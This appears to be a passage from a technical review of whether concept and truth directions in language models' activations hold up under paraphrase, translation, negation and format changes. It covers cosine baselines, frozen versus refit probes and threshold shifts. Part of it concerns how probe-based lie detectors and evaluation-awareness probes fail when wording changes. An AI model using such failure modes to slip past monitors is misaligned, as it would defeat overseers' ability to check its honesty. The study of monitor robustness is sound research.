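Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, extended this to paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They used about 2,000 pairs of short sentences and reversed the scale, so 0 means unrelated and 1 means the nearest neighbours agree. In DeepSeek-V3, similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and clearly fell only at the last layer. Translations followed nearly the same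 curve.

Two of their results complicate the case for reading from middle layers. When the researchers kept the activations of several tokens in order, sentence pairs with the same grammar but unrelated meanings had a similarity above 0.7 at every layer. Middle layers therefore still contain information about grammar, and a concept direction fitted there can pick it up. Similarity between paraphrases also peaked much earlier in Gemma-3-12B than in DeepSeek-V3, then fell to its lowest point in the network, so a layer that suits one model may be a poor choice in another.

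Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used a different measure on the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B. For each of 300 sentences, Karne recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of two versions, then divided the number active in both by the number active in at least one.

| What differs between the two texts | Mean overlap | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|
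| Script (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters) | 0.73 | High until a sharp drop near the output |
| Wording (English paraphrases) | 0.63 | Roughly flat |
| Language (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 | High early, then falls through the second half |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 | Peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers |
| Everything, including meaning (English and unrelated Russian) | 0.13 | Baseline for the row above |

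Only the comparison between English and a Russian paraphrase shows the expected peak. The flat curve for English paraphrases is hard to interpret because Karne compared it with a perfect overlap of 1.0 rather than with the overlap between unrelated English sentences. Unrelated sentences might also share many features in early layers, for example because most sentences end in a full stop.

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, found that the activations of English sentences and their translations matched best in the middle layers of LLaMA3-8B, though Japanese and Korean never fully merged with English. A small set of neurons seems to help produce this match. Setting 1,000 selected MLP neurons (0.2% of the total) to zero sharply reduced the difference in similarity between translated and unrelated pairs, while zeroing 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost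 no effect.

A comparison of two image models suggests that the late decline comes from the training objective, although the models also differ in other ways. Acevedo and colleagues tested both on pairs of photographs of the same kind of object. A model trained to predict the next piece of an image matched the pairs best 42% of the way through its layers, where it scored about 0.65 (lower is better), and its score worsened to about 0.85 at the last layer. DINOv2, which is trained to produce useful final-layer activations, improved all the way to the last layer, where it scored about 0.35.

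### Why raw cosine similarity can mislead

Many comparisons use the cosine similarity between two activations, which can be high even for unrelated sentences if all activations share a large component. Suppose every sentence's activation has a first entry of about 10, and the average activation is (10, 0). Two sentences with activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) then have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. Activations therefore can't be assumed to be nearly perpendicular, as random directions in a large space are. Concept directions mostly avoid this problem because subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component.

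The shared component can be very large. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied 21 models at the layers where languages overlapped most. Random pairs of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model. The average was 0.99 both in SmolLM3-3B, which scored 0.70 out of 1 on a measure of how much languages mix, and in OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English and scored only 0.15.

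No single cosine value counts as high in every model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between different prompts is around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but around 0.8 in a Pythia model. The value can also change with depth. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that random words in GPT-2 had a cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) describes later work in which the shared component of such models peaked in the middle layers. In that case, the raw cosine between paraphrases could peak there too, even if those layers captured meaning no better than others.

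A study of paraphrases therefore needs a baseline from unrelated sentences at every layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), which applies the idea to computer code, averages over 10,000 random pairs:

*baseline at layer ℓ = average of cos(activation of xᵢ at ℓ, activation of yᵢ at ℓ)*

The useful measure is how much higher the paraphrases' cosine is than this baseline. The unrelated sentences should match the paraphrases in language, format and approximate length, because sharing these can also raise the cosine. Another option is to subtract the layer's average activation before computing any cosines.

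Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, included such a baseline for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The cosine between the same question in two languages rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell in the last ones. The cosine between different questions in one language fell and then rose. A component shared by all activations would have pushed both curves in the same direction, so it can't explain the plateau.

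A layer can show a real peak in similarity and still encode the surface form. In the models where languages mixed most, Holmström and colleagues found layers in which two dimensions held 98% of the variation. Probes that used only the remaining dimensions could still identify which of ten languages a text was in, with 96 to 99% accuracy.

### Sentiment at commas and names

Reading only the last token can miss information that the model stores at earlier tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that models store sentiment at tokens with no sentiment of their own, including commas, full stops and names. They gave Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, one-sentence film reviews followed by "Review Sentiment:". They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

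Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions from all tokens changed accuracy by less than 1%. Replacing each comma's whole activation with an average one reduced accuracy by 19 points, only one point more than removing the sentiment direction there.

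The commas look less important when measured by the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. Removing the direction everywhere reduced this difference by 71%, compared with only 18% for removing it at commas.

A second task used short stories. In one, for example, John hates parties and Mark loves them, and the model has to predict how John feels about an invitation. Some attention heads carried information from the opening phrase, especially its comma, to the later mention of "John" and to the word "feels". Swapping in activations from a version with the opposite preferences reduced the difference in scores by 37% when done at the commas and by 38% when done at the words before them.

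Punctuation mattered more when more irrelevant text followed each preference. In stories where each preference ended in a full stop, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases before them. This ratio rose to 1.15 with 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each preference.

This creates a problem for tests of rewording. "The plot is thin, but I loved it" can become "I loved it despite the thin plot", which has no comma and ends in "plot" instead of "it". A reading at the comma has no counterpart in the paraphrase, and a reading at the last word compares different words in different positions. If the reading drops, the direction may still represent sentiment, but the information may be at another token. Two sentences can also look similar only because they end in the same punctuation. Acevedo and colleagues left out the last two tokens of their sentences to avoid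 this.

One solution is to put every version into a template with a fixed ending, as Zou and colleagues do, so that the last token is always the same word. Another is to average over several tokens, which Acevedo and colleagues found matched translations better than the last token alone, presumably because translations put the same information in different places. But Karne found that only the last token clearly separated related from unrelated texts. Sadeghi and Becker also found that the last token detected truthfulness and sentiment better in all three models than max pooling over the tokens, the method used in AxBench. Since no rule is best everywhere, a fair test of rewording requires choosing the rule on the original texts and applying it unchanged to the reworded ones.

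### Choosing the layer without the test data

Trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one makes a direction look better than it is. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers contains information about a concept, and a researcher tests a direction from each layer on 100 examples, half of them positive. Each direction's accuracy would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the layers were independent, the best direction would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real effect is smaller, but searching over tokens as well makes it larger.

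Tigges and colleagues tested sentiment directions extracted from simple templates on real film reviews, and they report the best result across layers. Their best direction flipped the model's answer in 53.5% of cases, probably somewhat more often than a direction from a layer chosen in advance would have.

Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the layer beforehand, as Sadeghi and Becker did, or by choosing it on separate labelled examples. For a test of rewording, those examples should use the original wording and exclude the sentences whose paraphrases are in the test. If a researcher picks the layer where the direction scores highest on the test paraphrases, the result shows only that some layer works for those paraphrases, and the direction may still fail on new ones.

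## What it means for a direction to survive rewording, and how to test it

Once the layer, the token and the direction are fixed on the original texts, a researcher can reword the texts and compare the readings. Whether a change in the readings counts as a failure depends on what ought to stay the same. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, give a formal answer. Let x be an input that expresses a concept, t a change to the input that preserves the concept, and f the network's representation of it. The representation is invariant if

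*f(t(x)) = f(x) for every such change t*

The whole activation can't be invariant in this sense, because a model has to keep track of whether a text is in French in order to continue it in French. A reading can be. If a(x) is the activation for input x and v is the concept direction, the condition becomes

*v · a(t(x)) = v · a(x), or equivalently v · (a(t(x)) − a(x)) = 0*

A rewording leaves the reading unchanged if and only if the direction is perpendicular to the resulting shift in the activation. A good direction must also separate positive examples from negative ones, since a direction along which activations never vary would meet the first condition too.

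Real representations meet the condition only approximately. Opiełka and colleagues looked for parts of Llama 3.1 models that represent relations such as "opposite of" in a stable way. Even in the most stable parts, representations of prompts with the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Exact invariance would give 1. Most tests therefore require only that positives still score above negatives after the rewording, even if all the scores have moved. Invariance also doesn't imply that the model relies on the representation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the attention heads with the most stable outputs are mostly not the ones that most affect the answer.

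### Changes that keep the meaning, and negation

Rewordings of a single sentence can differ a great deal in how much they change.

| Change | "Most owls hunt at night" becomes | What changes besides the words |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | Most owls hunt after dark. | Very little |
| Restructuring | Night is when most owls hunt. | Word order, and so the last word |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | Most owls go hunting at night. | Whatever the translation system happens to alter |
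| Translation | La plupart des hiboux chassent la nuit. | Nearly every token |
| Question format | Do most owls hunt (A) by day or (B) at night? | The task and the form of the answer |
| Style | tbh most owls hunt at night lol | Grammar and tone |
| Spelling noise | Msot owls hutn at night. | How the text splits into tokens |

Only spelling noise is sure to preserve the intended meaning, as long as the text stays legible. The French sentence is slightly narrower than the English one, because "hiboux" are owls with ear tufts and French calls other owls "chouettes". The instruction around a text can change too. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) translated the query into other languages and also replaced the answer options "True" and "False" with "Valid" and "Invalid" or "Yes" and "No". The new options made little difference to probes on Llama-3.1 but a large difference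 on Gemma-2.

Some researchers compare rewordings by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens of a text. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, rewrote medical exam questions in four styles. Average perplexity was 8.6 for textbook prose, 13.1 for a patient's wording, 51.6 for colloquial text and 62.0 for the shorthand of clinical notes. But perplexity measures how unusual the new text is rather than how much it differs from the original. For example, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that translating statements into French and Spanish didn't measurably raise perplexity.

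Negation can make a true statement false, as in "Most owls do not hunt at night". For truth, it is therefore not one of the changes t in the definition, and a truth direction whose reading stayed the same would be wrong. A researcher who adds negated statements to a test has to reverse their labels. With the old labels, a perfect truth direction would get an AUC of 0 on them. Negation doesn't change whether a text is about owls, so the reading for that concept should stay the same. Researchers therefore have to list the permitted changes separately for each concept.

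A direction can also treat the word "not" as a sign of falsehood. One correct answer in Mishra and colleagues' data was that the drug bromocriptine "is not likely to be the causative agent" of a patient's symptoms. Their probe on Llama-3-8B gave this answer a 0.000 probability of being correct.

### Frozen tests, refit tests and cosines

In a frozen test, the researcher fits a direction on one wording and scores it, unchanged, on another. This is the test that matters for a monitor such as a lie detector. In a refit test, the researcher fits a new direction on some of the reworded texts and scores it on others to see whether the concept can still be separated there. Haller and colleagues use refit tests because a frozen probe can fail even if the model represents the concept well in the new wording. A researcher can also compute the cosine similarity between the directions fitted on the two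 wordings, without scoring any texts.

These tests can give completely different results. Suppose each activation has two entries. In the original wording, the positives are (3, 3) and (2, 4), and the negatives are (1, 1) and (0, 2). The difference of means is (2, 2). Along this direction, both positives have a reading of 12 and both negatives have a reading of 4, so it separates them perfectly.

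Rewording moves the positives to (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the negatives to (1, 3) and (0, 4). The frozen direction now gives all four examples a reading of 8. AUC counts a tie as half, so it falls to 0.5. This drop alone doesn't show that the model has lost the concept.

The difference of means on the reworded examples is (2, −2). It gives the positive examples readings of 4 and 0 and the negative examples readings of −4 and −8, for an AUC of 1.0. The cosine similarity between (2, 2) and (2, −2) is 0, although both directions have the same first entry.

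That first entry is the concept, which is higher for positives and doesn't change with rewording in any example. The second entry is wording, perhaps formality. The positives are more formal in the original texts and the negatives in the reworded ones, so each fitted direction includes formality, but with opposite signs. Pooling the two sets of examples gives (2, 0), which contains only the concept and has an AUC of 1.0 on both sets. Because rewording shifts every activation by (0, −2) or (0, 2), this is also the only direction, up to length and sign, that satisfies the exact definition of invariance.

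Mishra and colleagues provide real data for this comparison. They took 500 questions from medical licensing exams, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write every pair in all four styles. They fitted logistic regression probes for correctness on 400 of the questions and tested them on the other 100. Every prompt ended with the same request for a yes or no, so the last token stayed the same. The table shows the AUC, averaged over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

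| Style of the test questions | Frozen (fitted on textbook style) | Refit (fitted on the style tested) | Pooled (fitted on all four styles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.763 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.684 | 0.663 |

For the patient style, refitting the probe removes the whole loss. Right and wrong answers are about as separable in the activations as they are for textbook prose, and the frozen probe does worse because of the direction it learned. For clinical notes, the frozen probe loses 0.149, and refitting recovers only 0.053. Most of the loss remains because right and wrong answers are harder to separate in these activations, at least with a linear probe trained on 400 questions. With 100 test questions, differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

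### What a cosine between two directions can show

A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what chance and perfect agreement would give. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) puts at 0.016 to 0.020 for the models it covers. To estimate the cosine for perfect agreement, a researcher can fit the direction twice on the same wording, using separate halves of the examples, and compare the two.

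Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how rewording affects a direction meant to show whether a model is being tested. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then put the same tasks into each. Each pairing of an evaluation framing with an ordinary-use framing gave a direction, 36 in total. Directions from the same pairing but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairings had a cosine of 0.37. The lower figure is still far above chance, so the directions share something. Sampling of tasks can't explain the gap, because directions from separate halves of the tasks were nearly identical. The framings are not strict paraphrases, so some of the gap may reflect differences in meaning.

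Cosines between directions from different tasks are often low too. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.4 would be more than 20 standard deviations above chance in the model they used. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the cosines between correctness directions from three tasks were at most 0.31 in all five models. Neither result isolates the effect of rewording, because the tasks also differed in subject and kind of reasoning.

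A low cosine also doesn't guarantee that a frozen test will fail. Suppose the original texts give the direction (1, 3, 0) and the reworded ones give (1, 0, 3), where the first entry is the concept and the others are quirks of each wording. The cosine is 0.1. But if the second entry is the same in every reworded text, it adds the same amount to every reading, so the frozen direction still ranks those texts by the concept alone. In Azizian and colleagues' data, the correlation between cosine and how well a probe transferred was 0.59, so cosine accounted for about a third of the variation. Steering directions with a low cosine can also perform similarly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that directions from the same data but different types of prompt had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet many of them worked well on the same datasets and poorly on the same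 others.

### Building a fair test set

A paraphrase has to keep the original's label, and language models don't always do this. When Mishra and colleagues asked for rewrites of wrong answers, the rewriting model corrected them unless the prompt included an example of a wrong answer that stayed wrong after rewording. They then had two models from other companies judge the rewrites, and the judges differed greatly in strictness. At one cutoff, GPT-5 Nano flagged 40% of the rewritten wrong answers in the test set, while Grok 4.3 flagged only one. Removing the flagged questions changed the average loss by at most 0.0023 with either judge. Using a different model to write the paraphrases gave an average loss of 0.079 instead of 0.095.

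The test also needs the same held-out items in their original wording. Without them, we can't tell whether a drop comes from the new items or the new wording. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on incorrect answers, and trained probes to tell the two versions' activations apart. The probes' AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions.

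Rewording may not have caused this apparent collapse. Zolfaghari gives no score for those 106 questions in their original form, and warns that the fine-tuned models in this experiment may have differed from the earlier ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was also about the same after synonym swaps (0.587), restructuring (0.593) and back-translation (0.579). If the wording were responsible, swapping a few synonyms should probably lower AUC less than the other changes.

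Leaks between training and test data have the opposite effect and hide a real loss. In an earlier version of their analysis, Mishra and colleagues tested the reworded styles on all 500 questions, including those the probe had been trained on in textbook style. The average loss was 0.053 instead of 0.095. Choosing the layer on test data can also hide some of the loss. The 0.095 comes from picking the best layer for each style on the test questions. When they picked it using only textbook-style questions, as someone with no reworded data would have to, the loss rose to 0.160.

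A test should hold out whole wordings as well as items. The pooled probe in the table was trained on every style it was tested on, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on a new style. When Mishra and colleagues added patient-style text to textbook training data, AUC rose from 0.696 to 0.699 on colloquial text and fell from 0.631 to 0.618 on clinical notes. In the worked example, pooling isolated the concept only because the two wordings shifted the direction by equal and opposite amounts.

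Adding more items in the same wording doesn't solve this. Noël found that changing only how the prompts described ordinary use moved the correlation between score and model size from 0.94 to −0.82 across four Qwen models. Noël also estimated how reliably such scores distinguish models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding tasks in a single wording would never raise reliability above 0.021, while adding wordings for the same tasks would raise it toward 0.541.

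Finally, the researcher should train a classifier that uses only the words in the text and test it on the same paraphrases as the direction, without retraining. If it does as well as the direction, the paraphrases share too much vocabulary with the originals for the test to show anything about meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 for a frozen correctness probe on paraphrased answers to new questions. But the paraphrases were the original answers, either unchanged or preceded by a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put", so any classifier that relied on the words of the answer would probably have passed too. Noël's test prompts had a related problem, because a classifier trained on word counts could tell the two classes apart with an AUC of 0.993.

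Length alone can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In Mishra and colleagues' rewritten questions, right answers tended to be longer, and word count alone gave an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77, about the same range as their probes. They also tested the frozen probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online, where right and wrong claims were nearly equal in length. Word count gave an AUC of only 0.51 on these questions, close to chance. The probes scored 0.68 and 0.70 on the two larger models, so those probes detect more than length. On the two smaller models, they scored only 0.54 and 0.61.

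### When only the threshold fails

A monitor raises an alarm when a reading exceeds a threshold, and rewording can make that threshold wrong even if positives still rank above negatives. In the worked example, suppose that rewording instead adds 5 to the second entry of every original example. The frozen direction (2, 2) then gives the positives a reading of 22 and the negatives a reading of 14. AUC is still 1.0, but a threshold of 8, halfway between the original groups, now classifies everything as positive, so accuracy is 50%. Moving the threshold to 18 restores accuracy to 100%, whereas no threshold could have separated the groups when all four readings were 8.

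In practice, rewording often changes the scale of a probe's scores and also makes their ranking less accurate. For Mishra and colleagues' probe on Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff on the predicted probability was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patient style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. They conclude that a change of style alters the scale of the scores but preserves the ranking. Their accuracy figures suggest that the ranking gets worse too. On colloquial text, replacing the 0.5 cutoff with the best one raised accuracy from 63.0% to 68.0%, still well below the 76.5% that the best cutoff gave on textbook questions.

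Accuracy at a new threshold can't replace AUC in diagnosing why a probe fails on new data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe for whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, its accuracy was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with one chosen on the new data. The old threshold may simply have been wrong for the new data, but the two figures also add up to about 100%, which could be a sign of class imbalance. If about 87% of the examples belonged to one class, the probe would get these accuracies when the old threshold put nearly everything in the smaller class and the new one put nearly everything in the larger. In that case, the probe might rank the examples no better than chance.

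A new threshold also requires labelled examples in the new wording, and it works only if the monitor can detect which wording each input uses. In the example above, the shifted negatives score 14 and the original positives score only 12, so AUC falls from 1.0 within each wording to 0.75 when the two are mixed.

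## Truth directions under rewording

Truth is a convenient concept for testing rewording because simple factual statements are easy to label, and rewording them doesn't change the label. Anyone can check whether Paris is in France, however the sentence is phrased. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected simple true and false statements on six topics and trained a small neural network to tell them apart from a model's activations. According to Azizian and colleagues, classifiers trained on several topics could also judge statements on a topic left out of training. Marks and Tegmark then found that in large enough models a single direction could separate true statements from false ones, and that it also worked across topics and some sentence structures.

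Negation caused the first serious setback. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and tested the trained classifiers on negated statements. Accuracy fell by roughly 20%, although a classifier that tracked truth should have reversed its output when a statement was negated. Researchers still disagree about whether the failure came from the classifiers or the models.

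### A general direction and one that depends on polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed that truth occupies two directions. Along the general one, true statements score high whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, the order depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated: true statements score high if they are affirmative and low if they are negated. We can write this as a formula. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the activation,

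*a = τ g + τ p q*

where g is the general direction and q the polarity-dependent one. The product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for the false statement "Paris is not in France". In statements like these, q therefore tracks whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of what "not" does to the sentence.

On affirmative statements alone, the difference of means is 2(g + q), so a direction fitted there mixes the two. If g and q are at right angles, the gap between true and false negated statements along g + q is

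*(g + q) · 2(g − q) = 2(|g|² − |q|²)*

The frozen direction works on negated statements only if the general part, g, is longer than q. Suppose g is (1, 0) and q is (0, 2). True and false affirmative statements are at (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the fitted direction is (2, 4). True negated statements, at (1, −2), get a reading of −6 and false ones get 6, so the AUC is 0. If q is instead (0, 0.5), the direction is (2, 1), true negated statements get 1.5 and false ones get −1.5, and the AUC is 1.0.

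Whether a truth direction survives rewording can depend on the layer it is taken from. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, where 0.5 is chance. The probes in these layers ranked false statements above true ones, as they would if they were detecting whether the city and country match. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

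Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general one about 0.10. At layer 12 both explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. Bürger and colleagues had analysed only layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two directions found there as reflecting a stage in processing when the model has only partly combined "not" with the fact.

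Researchers disagree about whether truth probes fail on negated statements because of the probes or the models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the failures to weak models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them without retraining on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They concluded that only capable models have a consistent truth direction.

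The trend is suggestive, but they treated any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so a topic at 0.55 counted the same as one at 1.0. They also read each model at a single layer, layer 12 or 13 in every model with up to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so small differences between topics could push the AUC to either side of 0.5. Llama-2-7B may lack a general truth direction or form one after layer 12.

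The formula suggests that probes fail on negated statements for different reasons at different depths. In the early layers, g is short because the model has not yet computed how "not" changes the statement, so no choice of training data would produce a good general truth direction there. Once g has appeared, the failure comes from training the probe only on affirmative statements, which can't distinguish g + q from g. Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves this because the polarity part cancels and the difference of means becomes 2g. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the training data helped, although their probes remained imperfect on other datasets.

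Language models seem to represent negation in a way that doesn't depend on which word expresses it. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that adding or subtracting one direction while a model translates a sentence can insert or remove negation, and that directions computed in one language still have strong effects in others.

### Why a refit test on negation is too easy

Haller and colleagues came to a different conclusion from Bao and colleagues. In their refit tests on Llama 3.1 8B, negating every statement in the dataset left the AUC unchanged for both a linear and a non-linear probe. They infer that the representation of truth is robust to negation and that the earlier failures came from the trained probes.

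However, a refit probe can pass this test even if the model ignores the word "not". If g is zero, the activations contain only q, which tracks whether the city and country match. On a dataset in which every statement is negated, a match always means that the statement is false. The new probe can therefore separate true from false as well as the old one did by learning q with the opposite sign. A test requires the general direction only if it fits one probe to both affirmative and negated statements.

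One of their own results also supports this. When they asked the model directly whether each statement was correct, the AUC of its answers was noticeably lower on negated statements. The model has to process "not" to answer that question, but the refit probes don't need it to.

### From bare statements to questions and instructions

A lie detector will mostly run on conversations, so a truth direction fitted on isolated sentences has to work in that format too. Bao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by training probes on affirmative and negated statements, then applying them to question-answer pairs from the multiple-choice exam collection MMLU and the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The probes scored above chance on both, and usually did better when the prompt included a few worked examples, even if most were wrong.

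The practical gain was modest. Of the model's trivia answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct.

The frozen probes generally did better on MMLU than probes refit on MMLU itself, although refit probes usually do better. The refit probes had only about 4,000 training examples for activations with 4,096 entries, and exam questions are more varied than statements about cities. A low refit score can therefore come from too few or too noisy examples, so it is only a lower limit on how well the activations separate true from false.

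Adding an instruction can change a truth direction more than rewording the instruction does. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions fitted on the two formats were almost perpendicular through the early and middle layers. When they applied probes fitted on bare statements to the question format, AUC on simple facts dropped sharply at some layers but not at others. Because the two formats end in different tokens, they repeated the comparison with a full stop at the end of both, and the result held in the layers where truth directions emerge.

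Probes fitted under differently worded instructions, such as a request for "TRUE or FALSE" and a question about the statement's truthfulness, were closely aligned with one another. The direction changed much more between bare statements and prompts that asked for a judgement. At the end of a bare statement, the model only has to predict what comes next, while after "Answer:" it has to produce a verdict. A direction fitted after "Answer:" may therefore partly represent the coming "yes", which coincides with truth whenever the model answers correctly.

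The instruction also helped probes generalize. Probes trained on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to facts about cities when both came as bare text, but their average AUC on those facts was 0.96 under instructions to judge correctness. Fitting a truth direction on bare statements and then using it in a chat therefore risks a mismatch, which researchers could avoid by fitting it in the chat format. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain affirmative and negated statements could perform poorly once the text was part of a chat.

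### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller and colleagues ran the broadest set of refit tests, with more than 2,000 probes, to test whether a model's representation of truth gets worse as statements look less like the model's training data. They used ten models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's True-False statements, MMLU, TruthfulQA, and OpenBookQA's science questions. For the last three, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers.

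They altered every dataset in five ways: making one to five random character changes, inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, negating the sentence, rearranging it into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and machine-translating it into French and Spanish. For each version, they fitted a linear probe and a three-layer neural network to the last token's activation. They also measured the model's own answer as the probability it gave to "correct" rather than "incorrect" after six worked examples.

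To put all the alterations on one scale, the study used average perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity. Perplexity is a reasonable measure for typos and odd phrasing. For an OLMo model, whose training data is public, perplexity was higher for versions whose six-token sequences were rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and sequence frequency.

On True-False, all three measures started at an AUC of 0.96 or more for Llama 3.1 8B and declined as perplexity rose. For typos, punctuation and Yoda's word order, the loss was roughly proportional to the rise in perplexity. Translation, however, lowered AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of a straight line fitted to AUC against perplexity, where a more negative slope means a faster loss.

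| Model | True-False, linear probe | True-False, non-linear probe | True-False, model's answer | MMLU, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 |
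| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 |

(The main text gives −0.43 for the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B and −0.46 for the non-linear one, the reverse of the study's own tables, which the table above follows. Nothing depends on this, since the standard errors are about 0.07.)

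Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation, so it must lie between −1 and 1. Several of their slopes fall outside that range, including one of −5.30. The slopes can't be changes in AUC per unit of perplexity either, because a slope of −0.43 would then mean that a probe's AUC fell from 0.96 to chance (0.5) when perplexity rose by about one unit. They could plausibly be percentage points of AUC per unit of perplexity, but Haller and colleagues don't state the scale.

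If that guess is right, comparisons between models are unreliable. A stronger model usually assigns lower perplexity to the same text, so the altered versions probably cover a narrower range of perplexity, and the same loss of AUC produces a steeper slope. This could explain some of the 70B model's steep slopes, which Haller and colleagues take as a sign that larger models may have less robust representations. It could also affect their comparison of MMLU subjects, in which they were surprised that some subjects with familiar wording degraded fastest. Professional medicine has both the lowest perplexity (4.99) and the steepest slope (−2.25), as we would expect if the perplexity scale were partly responsible.

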